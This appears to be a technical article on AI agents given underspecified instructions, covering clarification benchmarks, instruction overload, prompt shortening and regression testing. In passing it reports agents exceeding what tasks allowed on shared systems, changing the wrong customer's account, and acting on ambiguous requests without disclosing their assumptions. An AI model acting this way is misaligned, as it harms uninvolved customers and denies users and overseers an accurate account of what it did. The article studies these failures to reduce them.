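*LHAW* takes tasks that agents can already make good progress on and removes information from the instructions. The method has three steps:

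1. A language model splits the instructions into pieces, such as a file name or a date range. It rates how badly the task needs each piece (criticality) and how easily an agent could work it out (guessability), both on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying criticality by one minus guessability gives the piece's priority.
2. The model removes one or two pieces, guided by these priorities.
3. Agents attempt each shortened task several times. The researchers label the missing information critical if every attempt fails, and harmless if the agents reliably succeed anyway. Mixed results form a group in between. They discard cases where the shortened instructions describe a different but complete task, such as finding all users instead of users aged 18 to 34.

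This produced 285 shortened tasks from three existing benchmarks. The researchers ran agents on them with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Type of task | Full instructions | Shortened | Shortened, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Using online tools | 100% | 47% | 78% |
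| GPT-5.2 | Using online tools | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Office work | 61.5% | 31.8% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Repairing code | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Repairing code | 96% | 79% | 79% |

The size of the drop is partly a result of the design. Half of the online-tool tasks, for example, are ones that agents consistently failed without the missing piece. We learn more about the agents from how much they recovered by asking questions. Asking recovered over half of the loss on the online-tool tasks, but Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in only 11% of its code-repair attempts and gained nothing. GPT-5.2's 91% doesn't show that questions work better than full instructions, because some original tasks had several shortened versions and so counted more than once.

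Vague wording could be harder for agents to handle than a missing detail. Agents often made a confident but wrong assumption about a phrase such as "the file", whereas they sometimes asked a question when the detail was missing entirely.

Those models date from 2025, but newer ones have similar trouble. *AM-Bench* tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses. With full instructions, agents finished the task and respected its constraints in 76.5% of runs. This share fell to 19.4% when the instructions left out key details about inputs or tools, and to 12.5% when they left out the goal.

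The share of runs that finished the task without breaking the constraints fell to zero when the instructions left the constraints out. That is a harsh measure of the agents, because the environments offered tools for the forbidden actions and an agent can't obey a ban it hasn't been given. But an agent is in the same position when a developer has a rule in mind and doesn't write it down.

### When is a question worth asking?

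An agent that lacks a detail can ask the user or make an assumption. A simple rule is to ask when

p × C > Q,

where p is the chance that the assumption is wrong, C is the cost of acting on a wrong assumption, and Q is the cost of the question, including the user's time and any delay. The Lisbon trip could give these invented figures:

| | Hotel with free cancellation | Non-refundable flight |
|---|---|---|
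| Chance that the agent's assumption is wrong | 20% | 5% |
| Cost if it is wrong | $5 | $600 |
| Expected cost of assuming | $1 | $30 |
| Cost of asking | $2 | $2 |
| Better choice | Assume | Ask |

The agent should ask about the flight even though it is more likely to be right about the flight than about the hotel. With these costs, a question about the hotel is worth asking only if the chance of a mistake exceeds 40%, while a chance of 1 in 300 is enough to justify asking about the flight.

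The rule relies on the user knowing the answer and on the customer finding out about a wrong hotel in time to cancel it. A reversible action therefore does little harm only if the agent discloses what it assumed.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard that doesn't depend on p. An agent may act only if, for each assumption behind the action, the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled the matter, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. This requires a check even when a mistake is very unlikely, which would be tiresome for hotel bookings, but it seems the better rule for deletions and payments because agents are bad at estimating p.

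Agents often act on an ambiguous request without telling the user about the ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues tested 13 older agents in a situation where the request might have referred to a different record and the agent could undo its action. Twelve acted, and 11 of those told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### Acting on the wrong record

Zhao and colleagues' main experiments used actions that agents couldn't undo. In one of the 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations are under that name. The researchers kept the request the same and changed what the agent's search returned.

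| What the search returned | 36 older models: share of runs with the action | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One record, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two matches and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are much more careful, but only if the search result indicates a second record. When it showed a count of two, they always opened the second record and then never acted. When it showed no sign of a second record, they nearly always acted, just as they did when only one record existed. No agent can do much better in that situation without asking every time, because the tool gives it no reason for doubt.

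Zhao and colleagues then tested this by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code to a customer-service benchmark. When the lookup tool returned the added customer first, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whether it was the right one. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. In a real shop, the same mistake could cancel a stranger's order.

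The researchers' most effective remedy was to make the lookup tool withhold every account until the user supplied a matching street address. This ruled out changes to the wrong account, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one such customer. That result depends on the user knowing the address and being truthful.

Asking a question helps only if the answer can resolve the doubt. The two newest models made 14 changes after questioning the account. Ten of these followed an answer that couldn't distinguish between the two customers, and none followed an answer that could.

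### Looking before asking

An agent can often settle a doubt by looking something up, without any effort from the user. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist when the shopping cart already contains three other items. Unless the agent checks the cart and removes those items before placing the order, it will buy them too.

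In their system, a second agent reviews every action that would change something. It searches the record of earlier steps for facts the main agent has overlooked, and makes read-only requests for facts that haven't been collected. If it finds a conflict, it blocks the action and shows the main agent the evidence. On a hard set of tasks in everyday apps, this raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. A language model's review of 30 failed runs without the system suggests why both kinds of check help. In 11 runs, the agent never collected the information it needed, and in ten it had the information but didn't use it.

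It is especially important for an agent to look for missing requirements when the user doesn't know them either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through already, with only the response lost, so a simple retry charges customers twice. The owner can't warn the agent, because only customer complaints reveal the problem to the owner.

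Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each had five requirements that an agent could discover from the project, and the user's first instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks when the instructions stated all of them. With the partial instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%.

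Complaints from a simulated user helped, but GPT-5.6 Sol had fully solved only 29.7% of the tasks after four attempts. The agents tended to fix the specific fault the user complained about without finding the underlying rule. In 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers audited, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it.

The setting is deliberately difficult, but the gap it represents is common. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions omitted something the project turned out to need. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have come from the project.

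### Do agents ask the right questions?

When only the user knows the missing information, the agent has to notice the gap and ask. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tests this on underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from real projects. Its system separates detecting missing information from writing code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system resolved 69.40% of the tasks, compared with 61.20% for a standard single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complicated ones.

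An approach that uses less compute is to have a single agent report two kinds of doubt separately. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that an agent may have low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is incomplete, and that it should ask a question only when the request is incomplete. Matsnev's prompt has the agent rate its confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the request seems. If the incompleteness rating reaches 0.5, the agent must ask.

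Across five models, this made agents better at asking about incomplete requests and not asking about complete ones, but the results were uneven. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. On shopping tasks, it asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete requests, and most of its questions were about complete ones. GPT-5.1 was also consistently overconfident about its actions, which makes it hard to apply any rule that depends on p.

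Agents don't reliably ask more questions when an action could do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports that the potential damage barely affected how agents behaved. On shared systems, such as those that release software or direct traffic, they did more than the task allowed in 60% to 77% of runs. Vague wording did less harm when only one target was possible, so naming the exact server or database is an easy precaution.

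The harness also affects how often an agent asks questions. In the same study, one model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, its maker's harness, but in only 10.5% of runs in OpenCode. *AM-Bench* found one harness with a rate of 26.6% and three with rates between 8.5% and 10.7%. A developer who changes the harness but keeps the model may therefore get an agent that makes more assumptions.

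Agents are least likely to ask about the gaps that do the most hidden damage. *AM-Bench* estimates that if every question agents asked received a complete answer, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with missing constraints. A missing goal stops the work, which gives the agent a reason to ask, but an agent can keep working when a constraint is missing.

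### Why training may discourage questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that companies train language models mainly to answer questions and give them little guidance on when to ask one. The incentive to guess can be stronger for agents. Suppose training rewards only finished tasks and no user is there to reply. An agent that guesses correctly 30% of the time is rewarded in 30% of attempts, while one that stops to ask gets nothing. Such training would favour guessing even where a question would be better in real use. This is a plausible explanation for why agents guess, but it is hard to check because companies keep their training methods mostly secret.

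Deng and colleagues tried rewarding useful questions directly. They trained a small model to put questions to the user on the main agent's behalf, and scored each question by how much the answer helped to identify what the user wanted:

reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal, and the calculation averages over the goal's words so that long goals don't distort the score. A question whose answer makes the true goal more probable earns a positive reward, and asking nothing earns zero. Across five agents, the trained model raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task.

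The choice of reward made a large difference. In one comparison, agents completed 15.4% of tasks without questions from the small model and 17.8% with questions from the version trained on this reward. Success fell to 13.2% when Deng and colleagues instead trained the small model on a judge's ratings of question quality, which can be high even for questions that waste the user's time.

### When questions become a burden

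An agent that asks about every detail leaves the user to settle them all. Each question interrupts the user, and the job may stop until the answer arrives. On the online-tool tasks in *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Both models' success rates were 32 percentage points higher than without questions, but Sonnet 4.5 gained more than twice as much per question.

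One sentence in the prompt can change how many questions an agent asks and how much its score improves. When told that the user was in a live session waiting to help, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average progress score rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked less than half as many questions (124) and kept about two-thirds of the gain (16.7 points).

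How many questions an agent should ask depends on the application, so a model that is more inclined to ask, such as GPT-6 Astra, may suit some products but make others worse. For the Lisbon trip, the agent could ask for the travel dates before buying the flight, choose a hotel with free cancellation without asking, and tell the customer in the confirmation how long they have to change the hotel.

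## Would it help to specify everything?

When Yang and colleagues put one requirement at a time in a prompt, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met it 98.7% of the time on average. A developer who wants visa reminders can get them by adding one sentence, which also roughly halves the chance of a large loss at the next model update. Stating every requirement in the prompt works less well.

### What happens as the list gets longer

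Yang and colleagues wrote prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of the 20 requirements for each task. When prompts stated 19, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time and Llama 3.3 79.7%. In health advice and lesson planning, compliance fell from 95.0% with one requirement to 78.5% with 19.

Compliance fell by more than 5% for 37.5% of the requirements, and nearly disappeared for a few. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, and Llama's compliance with one about the availability of transport fell by 63.9%. Neither instruction obviously contradicts the others, so the researchers attribute the losses to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

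Stating a requirement usually helps a model meet it. In health advice and lesson planning, models met 83.6% of stated requirements but only 59.5% of unstated ones. However, an extra instruction can slightly reduce compliance with the others. For example, telling a trip advisor to open with a summary might raise how often it does so from 97% to 99%, but lower its compliance with the visa instruction from 95% to 88%.

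### Contradiction, interference and plain overload

Some instructions can't be followed together by any model, however capable, so the developer has to choose between them. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested every pair from a set of 22 instructions and found that 15 of the 231 pairs were impossible to follow together. Nine of the 15 included the instruction to answer in JSON, a data format that programs read. JSON has no place for a Markdown heading, for example. In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, obeyed the one about JSON and broke four others as a result.

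Other pairs of requirements can be met together, but models still fail to meet both. No answer had both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, perhaps because the models wrote the assumptions as bullets too. Anand and Chattaraj estimate that about 12% of possible pairs have this problem, though their confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%.

Models have more trouble following instructions as the number grows, even when the instructions are compatible. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 compatible constraints at a time and checked the answers with programs. Failing one constraint was only weakly correlated with failing another (the average correlation was 0.067). The chance of meeting all the constraints is therefore roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one, as it is when an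 agent has to guess several unstated choices. Each extra constraint also made the others slightly harder to meet, cutting the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous level.

If particular pairs of requirements caused most failures, a developer could find those pairs and separate them. But if failures mostly accumulate as the list grows, the developer needs a shorter list or a more reliable model.

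Rewriting the list of instructions helps some models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group the instructions, merge overlapping ones and state which take priority in a conflict. In prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the share followed rose by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not reliably change for Sonnet itself. In Vasileva's tests, asking models to plan first made no difference, and letting them correct their answers or try five times helped them meet only one or two more constraints.

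### Has the limit moved?

Models can now follow many more simple instructions at once than they could in 2025. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test in May 2026, in which newer models included all 500. When the list grew to 5,000 words, drawn from a larger vocabulary, GPT-5.5 included 99% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 about half.

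Arize, which sells tools for evaluating AI applications, concludes that very long instruction files are now practical. It also cautions that including required words is only a proxy for following instructions in general. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses about 50. That is acceptable for keywords but not for rules about payments.

Results look much worse when an answer has to satisfy every rule. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules covered matters such as length and the closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rule.

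| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

These figures are compatible with Arize's. If rules failed independently, Sonnet 5 would have followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with ten rules and 96.5% with 40. That small decline per rule is enough to make most essays break at least one. Formatting the rules as a Markdown list rather than plain text made little difference.

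Vasileva used harder constraints, such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The table gives the smallest number of constraints at which a model met all of them less than half the time.

| Model family | Earlier | Later | Latest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.2: 2 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 3 | GPT-5.5: 7 |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5: 2 | Opus 4.6: 3 | Opus 4.7: 6 |

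This limit is also rising quickly from a low starting point. It can be higher than seven for ordinary prompts, because few products ask for anything as awkward as an essay without the letter "h", but real prompts are demanding in other ways. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications, in which the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. None of these tests covers Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6, which may well do better.

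### When a vaguer prompt gives better code

A detailed prompt can also mislead a model. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) took programming tasks from two benchmarks and either removed one constraint or replaced precise words with vaguer ones. They gave the original and altered versions to ten models and ran the resulting programs.

| Change to the description | HumanEval (short descriptions) | LiveCodeBench (long descriptions) |
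|---|---|---|
| One constraint removed | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |

The constraints and worked examples in LiveCodeBench make up for much of what the altered text leaves out, which is a good reason to add an example or two to a short prompt.

The averages are also small partly because gains and losses on individual tasks offset each other. With vaguer wording, each model solved about 41 LiveCodeBench tasks it had previously failed and failed about 43 it had previously solved. With a constraint missing, it gained 29 and lost 39.

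Akli and colleagues read through the improvements to find out why they happened. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on 54 tasks after losing a constraint, and they found two main mechanisms:

- In 39% of cases, the constraint had led the model to write code that read its input in the wrong format.
- In 35%, the constraint had triggered a familiar algorithm that didn't fit the problem.

One task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. When the description included a limit on road lengths, the model subtracted the longest single road from its total instead of the longest path. Without the limit, it got the answer right.

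The team examined 52 cases in which vaguer wording improved the results of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model. In 27% of them, new variable names seemed to stop the model from reproducing a memorised wrong solution. In another 27%, more general terms led it to a better method. For example, it correctly solved a task about exchanging currencies between countries once the task was reworded to be about resources and "entities".

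These explanations are plausible but uncertain. Each model answered each version once, and any change of wording can make a borderline answer right or wrong. Akli and colleagues point to 69 tasks on which at least two models improved with vaguer wording, and 27 on which at least two improved with a constraint missing. But if ten models each improved on a random 3% to 4% of 1,055 tasks, there would be about 60 and 30 such tasks, respectively. Repeated runs would show how many of the improvements are real.

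For Claude Sonnet 4, removing a constraint still lost more tasks (69) than it gained (54). The study therefore supports developers testing whether a suspicious line in a prompt is helping, but not making prompts vague on purpose.

### Why providers recommend deleting instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic both now advise developers to shorten prompts written for older models. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 recommends starting again from "the smallest prompt that preserves the product contract", meaning what users have been promised it will do. Older prompts often prescribe each step because earlier models needed that. According to OpenAI, these instructions can now narrow the model's options or make its answers mechanical. It suggests keeping words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for rules without exceptions, such as those on safety and required output fields.

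In its guide for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic recommends deleting instructions such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task", along with separate checking steps in the harness. Since Opus 5 checks its work anyway, Anthropic says quality doesn't suffer, though it gives no figures. It also suggests adding instructions to keep answers short, limit the scope of tasks and control delegation, so a developer who follows all of this advice may end up with a prompt about as long as before.

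In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Shihipar as saying that the newest models "want a smaller system prompt".

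That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because Anthropic moved some of the instructions elsewhere. Those for code review and verification went into skills that the model loads when needed, and those for using tools went into the tools' descriptions. The claim also covers only what Anthropic's coding evaluations measure. In April, Anthropic's internal testing did not detect the harm done by one added line about length, so finding no loss in these evaluations doesn't rule out smaller losses.

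One of the edits is an example of a good deletion. The old prompt instructed Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. This was wrong for users who wanted documentation and for unusually complex code. The new prompt instead requires Claude to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code, which suits more projects.

### What a shorter prompt depends on

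When a developer deletes an instruction because the model already does what it says, the behaviour then depends on the model's default. The current trip advisor opens with a summary 97% of the time without being told to, two percentage points less than with the instruction. If the next model does so only 60% of the time, deleting the instruction will make a much larger difference.

The risk is smaller when the deleted instruction describes a method. If a prompt requires every itinerary to contain correct opening hours, it can safely leave the order of the searches to the model, because the developer can still check the hours against that requirement. Deleting the requirement itself would be riskier. Most of OpenAI's advice concerns instructions about method.

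A developer can also remove a requirement from the prompt but keep it on a separate list and continue to test for it. The prompt then contains only what the current model needs to be told, and the list records everything the product should do.

### Searching for the best prompt

Yang and colleagues automated the choice of what to state. Their method treats each requirement as a yes-or-no variable, 1 if the prompt states it and 0 if it doesn't. A prompt is then a string of ones and zeros, r, and the aim is to find

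r* = arg max f(r),

where f(r) is the average compliance across all the requirements, including those the prompt leaves out. Twenty requirements allow just over a million combinations, too many to try, so the search works as follows:

1. It builds a prompt from one combination and runs it on 30 training inputs.
2. Validators check every output against every requirement, stated or not.
3. A statistical method called a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator compares the combinations that scored well with those that scored badly, and proposes another that resembles the good ones.
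4. After nine prompts, the search keeps the best.

Scoring the unstated requirements is essential because otherwise a prompt could score well simply by asking for very little. If the search leaves out an instruction, the prompt loses points for any requirement the model then fails to meet.

The researchers compared this with three tools that rewrite the prompt's text. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites it once without testing the result. COPRO tries several versions and keeps the one whose outputs a judging model rates highest. COPRO-R, their own variant, scores versions by their average compliance with all requirements instead. They started from prompts with 19 requirements and used Llama 3.3.

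| Method | Code explanation | Trip advice | Product descriptions | Average gain (points) | Average prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | – | 299–342 |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 0.8 | 664–1,233 |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 2.2 | 207–351 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 5.8 | 220–337 |
| Search for a subset | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 3.8 | 147–187 |

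The subset search dropped about half the requirements and still improved the average. Yang and colleagues report that it used 41–45% fewer tokens, although the averages in their table show a reduction of 43–51%. COPRO-R kept more requirements but ordered them more logically and merged related ones.

Most of the improvement came from the other two tasks, and the trip advisor gained less than one point from either method. Part of COPRO-R's advantage also came from its larger budget. With the same $5 budget per run on code explanation, plain COPRO scored only 0.2% lower, though it took 2.8 times as long.

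In a test with a coding agent and a real 25-requirement prompt for building websites, the subset search raised compliance from 44.1% to 47.4% and cut the prompt's length by 72%. COPRO-R reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's ordinary optimiser reached 50.4% with a much longer prompt.

The scoring counts every requirement equally, which is a more serious weakness for a product like the trip advisor. A missing visa reminder lowers the score no more than a dull opening sentence. Conditional requirements count for even less, since the validators pass any output to which a requirement doesn't apply. If a requirement applies to 5% of requests, going from never meeting it to always meeting it raises a 20-requirement average by only a quarter of a percentage point. With 30 training inputs, only one or two might be relevant to that requirement. The published figures imply that the search dropped nearly half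 of the conditional requirements.

Developers could fix this by weighting requirements by importance and adding more test inputs for rare conditions. They would still need a reliable validator for every requirement and would have to repeat the search for each new model, because the best subset depends on that model's defaults. The search also can't find a requirement that nobody has thought of.

### Which requirements are worth stating

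A decision about whether to specify a requirement should start with the cost of a miss. Suppose that 40% of the trip advisor's customers are going abroad, that the model mentions visas to 90% of them by default and 98% when told to, and that each missed reminder costs $100 on average. The instruction then saves $3,200 per 1,000 requests, which would justify some harm to the rest of the answer. If another instruction raises the share of answers with an opening summary from 97% to 99%, and a missing summary costs five cents, it saves $1 per 1,000 requests.

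Conditional requirements usually belong in the prompt too, because models seldom meet them reliably by default and developers seldom see the failures. The instruction should state the condition. "For trips abroad, mention visa rules" is better than "mention visa rules", which a model that follows instructions literally may apply to a weekend in the customer's own country.

A developer should also state any requirement that one model version meets and another doesn't, even if the current version meets it every time. Developers can find many of these by running the old and new models on the same requests without the instruction. The safest instructions to delete are those that describe how to do the work and those for low-effort, universal habits that several successive models have shown without being told.

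## How can developers test for behaviour they never specified?

A developer can't test for a requirement until somebody has written it down, though it can be written outside the prompt. To test for a default behaviour such as the visa reminder, the developer can add it to a separate list of requirements, measure how often the current model includes it, and measure again after every change. The hardest part is noticing that the reminder belongs on the list.

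An ordinary regression test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. A language model can produce a different itinerary each time it receives the same request, so a test may fail one day and pass the next without any change to the application. Programmers call such tests flaky, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likens agent tests to them. Removing the deliberate randomness doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Ma and colleagues point out, answers can vary even when the model is set to always choose its most probable next word.

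Two good itineraries for China may share hardly any sentences, so a test has to check properties of the answer instead of its exact text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* suggests two older techniques. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that every output has a given property, such as an itinerary having as many days as the customer asked for. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a known way and checks how the output changes. For example, if two requests differ only in the order of their sentences, either both answers should mention visas or neither should. This test needs no expected answer, but a model that never mentions visas would pass it.

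### A procedure for the trip advisor

The procedure below combines recommendations from Yang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and Badagi and colleagues with the gradual releases that many software companies already use:

1. Collect requirements by brainstorming, looking for faults in sample outputs and reading user complaints.
2. Keep them all on one list, and mark which ones the prompt states.
3. Build a validator for each requirement and check its verdicts by hand.
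4. Run the current application on a fixed set of requests, and save the outputs and each requirement's pass rate as a baseline.
5. Run the same requests again whenever the model, the prompt or a setting changes.
6. Compare the pass rate of each requirement separately.
7. Release the new version to a small share of users first, and keep the old one ready.

After the fourth step, part of the trip advisor's list might look like this, with invented pass rates:

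| Requirement | In the prompt? | Applies to | Validator | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the number of days requested | No | Requests that give a length | Script | 99% |
| Open with a summary | No | Every request | Judging model | 97% |
| Mention visa rules | No | Foreign trips | Judging model | 90% |
| Warn about storms | Yes | Trips in a storm season | Judging model | 88% |

The list of requirements stays fairly stable, but the second column can change with each model. Yang and colleagues recommend testing every requirement on the list in the background, so that developers who switch models can decide again which ones they need to state in the prompt.

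If somebody thinks of a new requirement in six months, the developer can run a validator for it on the saved outputs and find out how often the old model met it.

### Where the list comes from

Developers can brainstorm requirements without looking at any model outputs. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for behaviours that, "if omitted, would likely frustrate or annoy users", and told it that each requirement should cover only one thing that can be checked. A list of known risks can also help. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts risks into factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability under change, and misuse. Going through these categories raises questions that a travel company may not have considered, such as what the advisor should do when a customer asks which malaria tablets to take.

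In error analysis, someone runs the application on sample requests, notes what is wrong with the answers and turns each fault into a requirement. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the methods together produced 38 candidate requirements for the trip advisor after near-duplicates were removed, and human annotators narrowed these to 20.

Complaints show that a requirement matters to at least one customer, but they arrive only after the damage is done. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 WIRED article about an AI trip advisor that caused chaotic experiences because it didn't mention the prerequisites of activities it suggested.

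### How many outputs does someone have to read?

In an appendix to the 2026 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs a developer must read to discover a missing requirement:

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here s is the desired chance of discovering the requirement, r is the share of inputs to which it applies, v is how often the model violates it when it applies, and n is the chance that the reader notices a violation. The product r × v × n is the chance that any one output reveals the problem. The formula assumes that the outputs are independent.

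Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model violates it half the time, and the reader always notices. Each output then has a 10% chance of revealing the problem. For a 95% chance of discovery, N = log(0.05) / log(0.9) = 28.4, so the developer has to read 29 outputs. That is a lot of itineraries to read after every change, and many requirements are harder to find:

| Requirement | Applies to | Violated | Noticed | Outputs to read |
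|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 50% | 100% | 29 |
| Storm warning | 5% | 50% | 50% | 239 |
| Storm warning, reading only trips in a storm season | 100% | 50% | 50% | 11 |
| Visa reminder that the current model always gives | 40% | 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

Developers save far more work by choosing the right requests than by reading carefully. A developer who suspects that the weather matters can collect a dozen requests for trips in storm seasons and probably find the fault in an hour.

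The last row is the most important for model updates. If the old model always mentions visas, the developer will never find an output that leaves them out. Error analysis can still uncover the requirement to mention them if the developer also runs the prompt on weaker models, as Yang and colleagues did, because a weaker model may well omit something that a stronger one supplies.

Before switching, the developer can also compare the saved outputs with the new model's and ask whether a customer would care about each difference. This can reveal a default behaviour that the new model lacks and that nobody had thought about.

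### Checking the validators

A validator can wrongly pass outputs much more often than it wrongly fails them, or the reverse. To check their validators, Yang and colleagues aimed to review ten outputs that each one had passed and ten that it had failed. A random sample would have been less useful. If a model meets a requirement 97% of the time, 20 random outputs will probably contain at most one failure, which is too few to judge whether the validator catches failures.

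*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five automatic metrics failed correct answers and passed wrong ones in a customer-service application. On the company's own test questions, the best metric passed an estimated 90.5% of correct answers, but also 37.5% of wrong ones. The second figure is very uncertain because the check included few wrong answers.

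Errors like these make a regression look smaller than it is. If a validator passes a share t of good outputs and a share f of bad ones, the measured change in the pass rate is the true change in the share of good outputs multiplied by t − f. With the figures above, t − f is 0.53, so a fall from 90% to 80% would appear as a fall from about 85% to 80%. Detecting that smaller fall takes about four times as many outputs as detecting the full fall would with an error-free validator.

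People also disagree about what counts as correct. Casey and colleagues asked an application which benefits someone could claim after voluntary redundancy, and its answer left one out. Two assessors marked the answer correct and the third marked it incomplete. The team decided that an answer to a request for a list is wrong if it misses any item. Such disagreements often mean that the requirement is vague, and Yang and colleagues suggest treating inconsistent verdicts from a validator as a sign of the same problem.

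### How large does a test have to be?

Suppose the old model mentions visas for 90% of foreign trips, and the developer wants to know if a new model does so for only 80%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (statisticians call the second figure the test's power). The number of outputs needed from each version is roughly

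(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would take about 680 outputs from each version. Someone who reads ten new itineraries after an update therefore has little chance of noticing either fall.

The 196 outputs should come from different requests, because running one request 196 times measures behaviour precisely for that request but shows very little about the others.

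The requirement should also apply to every output tested. If foreign trips were only 20% of the test requests and the validator passed every domestic trip automatically, the same fall would appear as a drop from 98% to 96%. Detecting that drop would take about 1,140 outputs per version.

Ma and colleagues recommend testing slices of the data, meaning groups of similar inputs, instead of single items or the whole dataset, partly because regressions can concentrate in one slice. In their study of toxic comments, 90% of the regressions on GitHub discussions involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of that dataset.

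Giving both models the same requests makes the comparison more sensitive. This invented example has 200 foreign trips:

| | New model mentions visas | New model doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model mentions visas | 155 | 25 | 180 |
| Old model doesn't | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Only the 30 requests on which the models differ provide evidence of a change. If the models were equally good, each would do better on about 15 of them, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about once in 3,000 comparisons (McNemar's test). An unpaired comparison of 90% with 80% would put the chance at about one in 200. When the models agree as often as they do here, running about 115 requests through both gives the same statistical power as 196 unpaired outputs per version.

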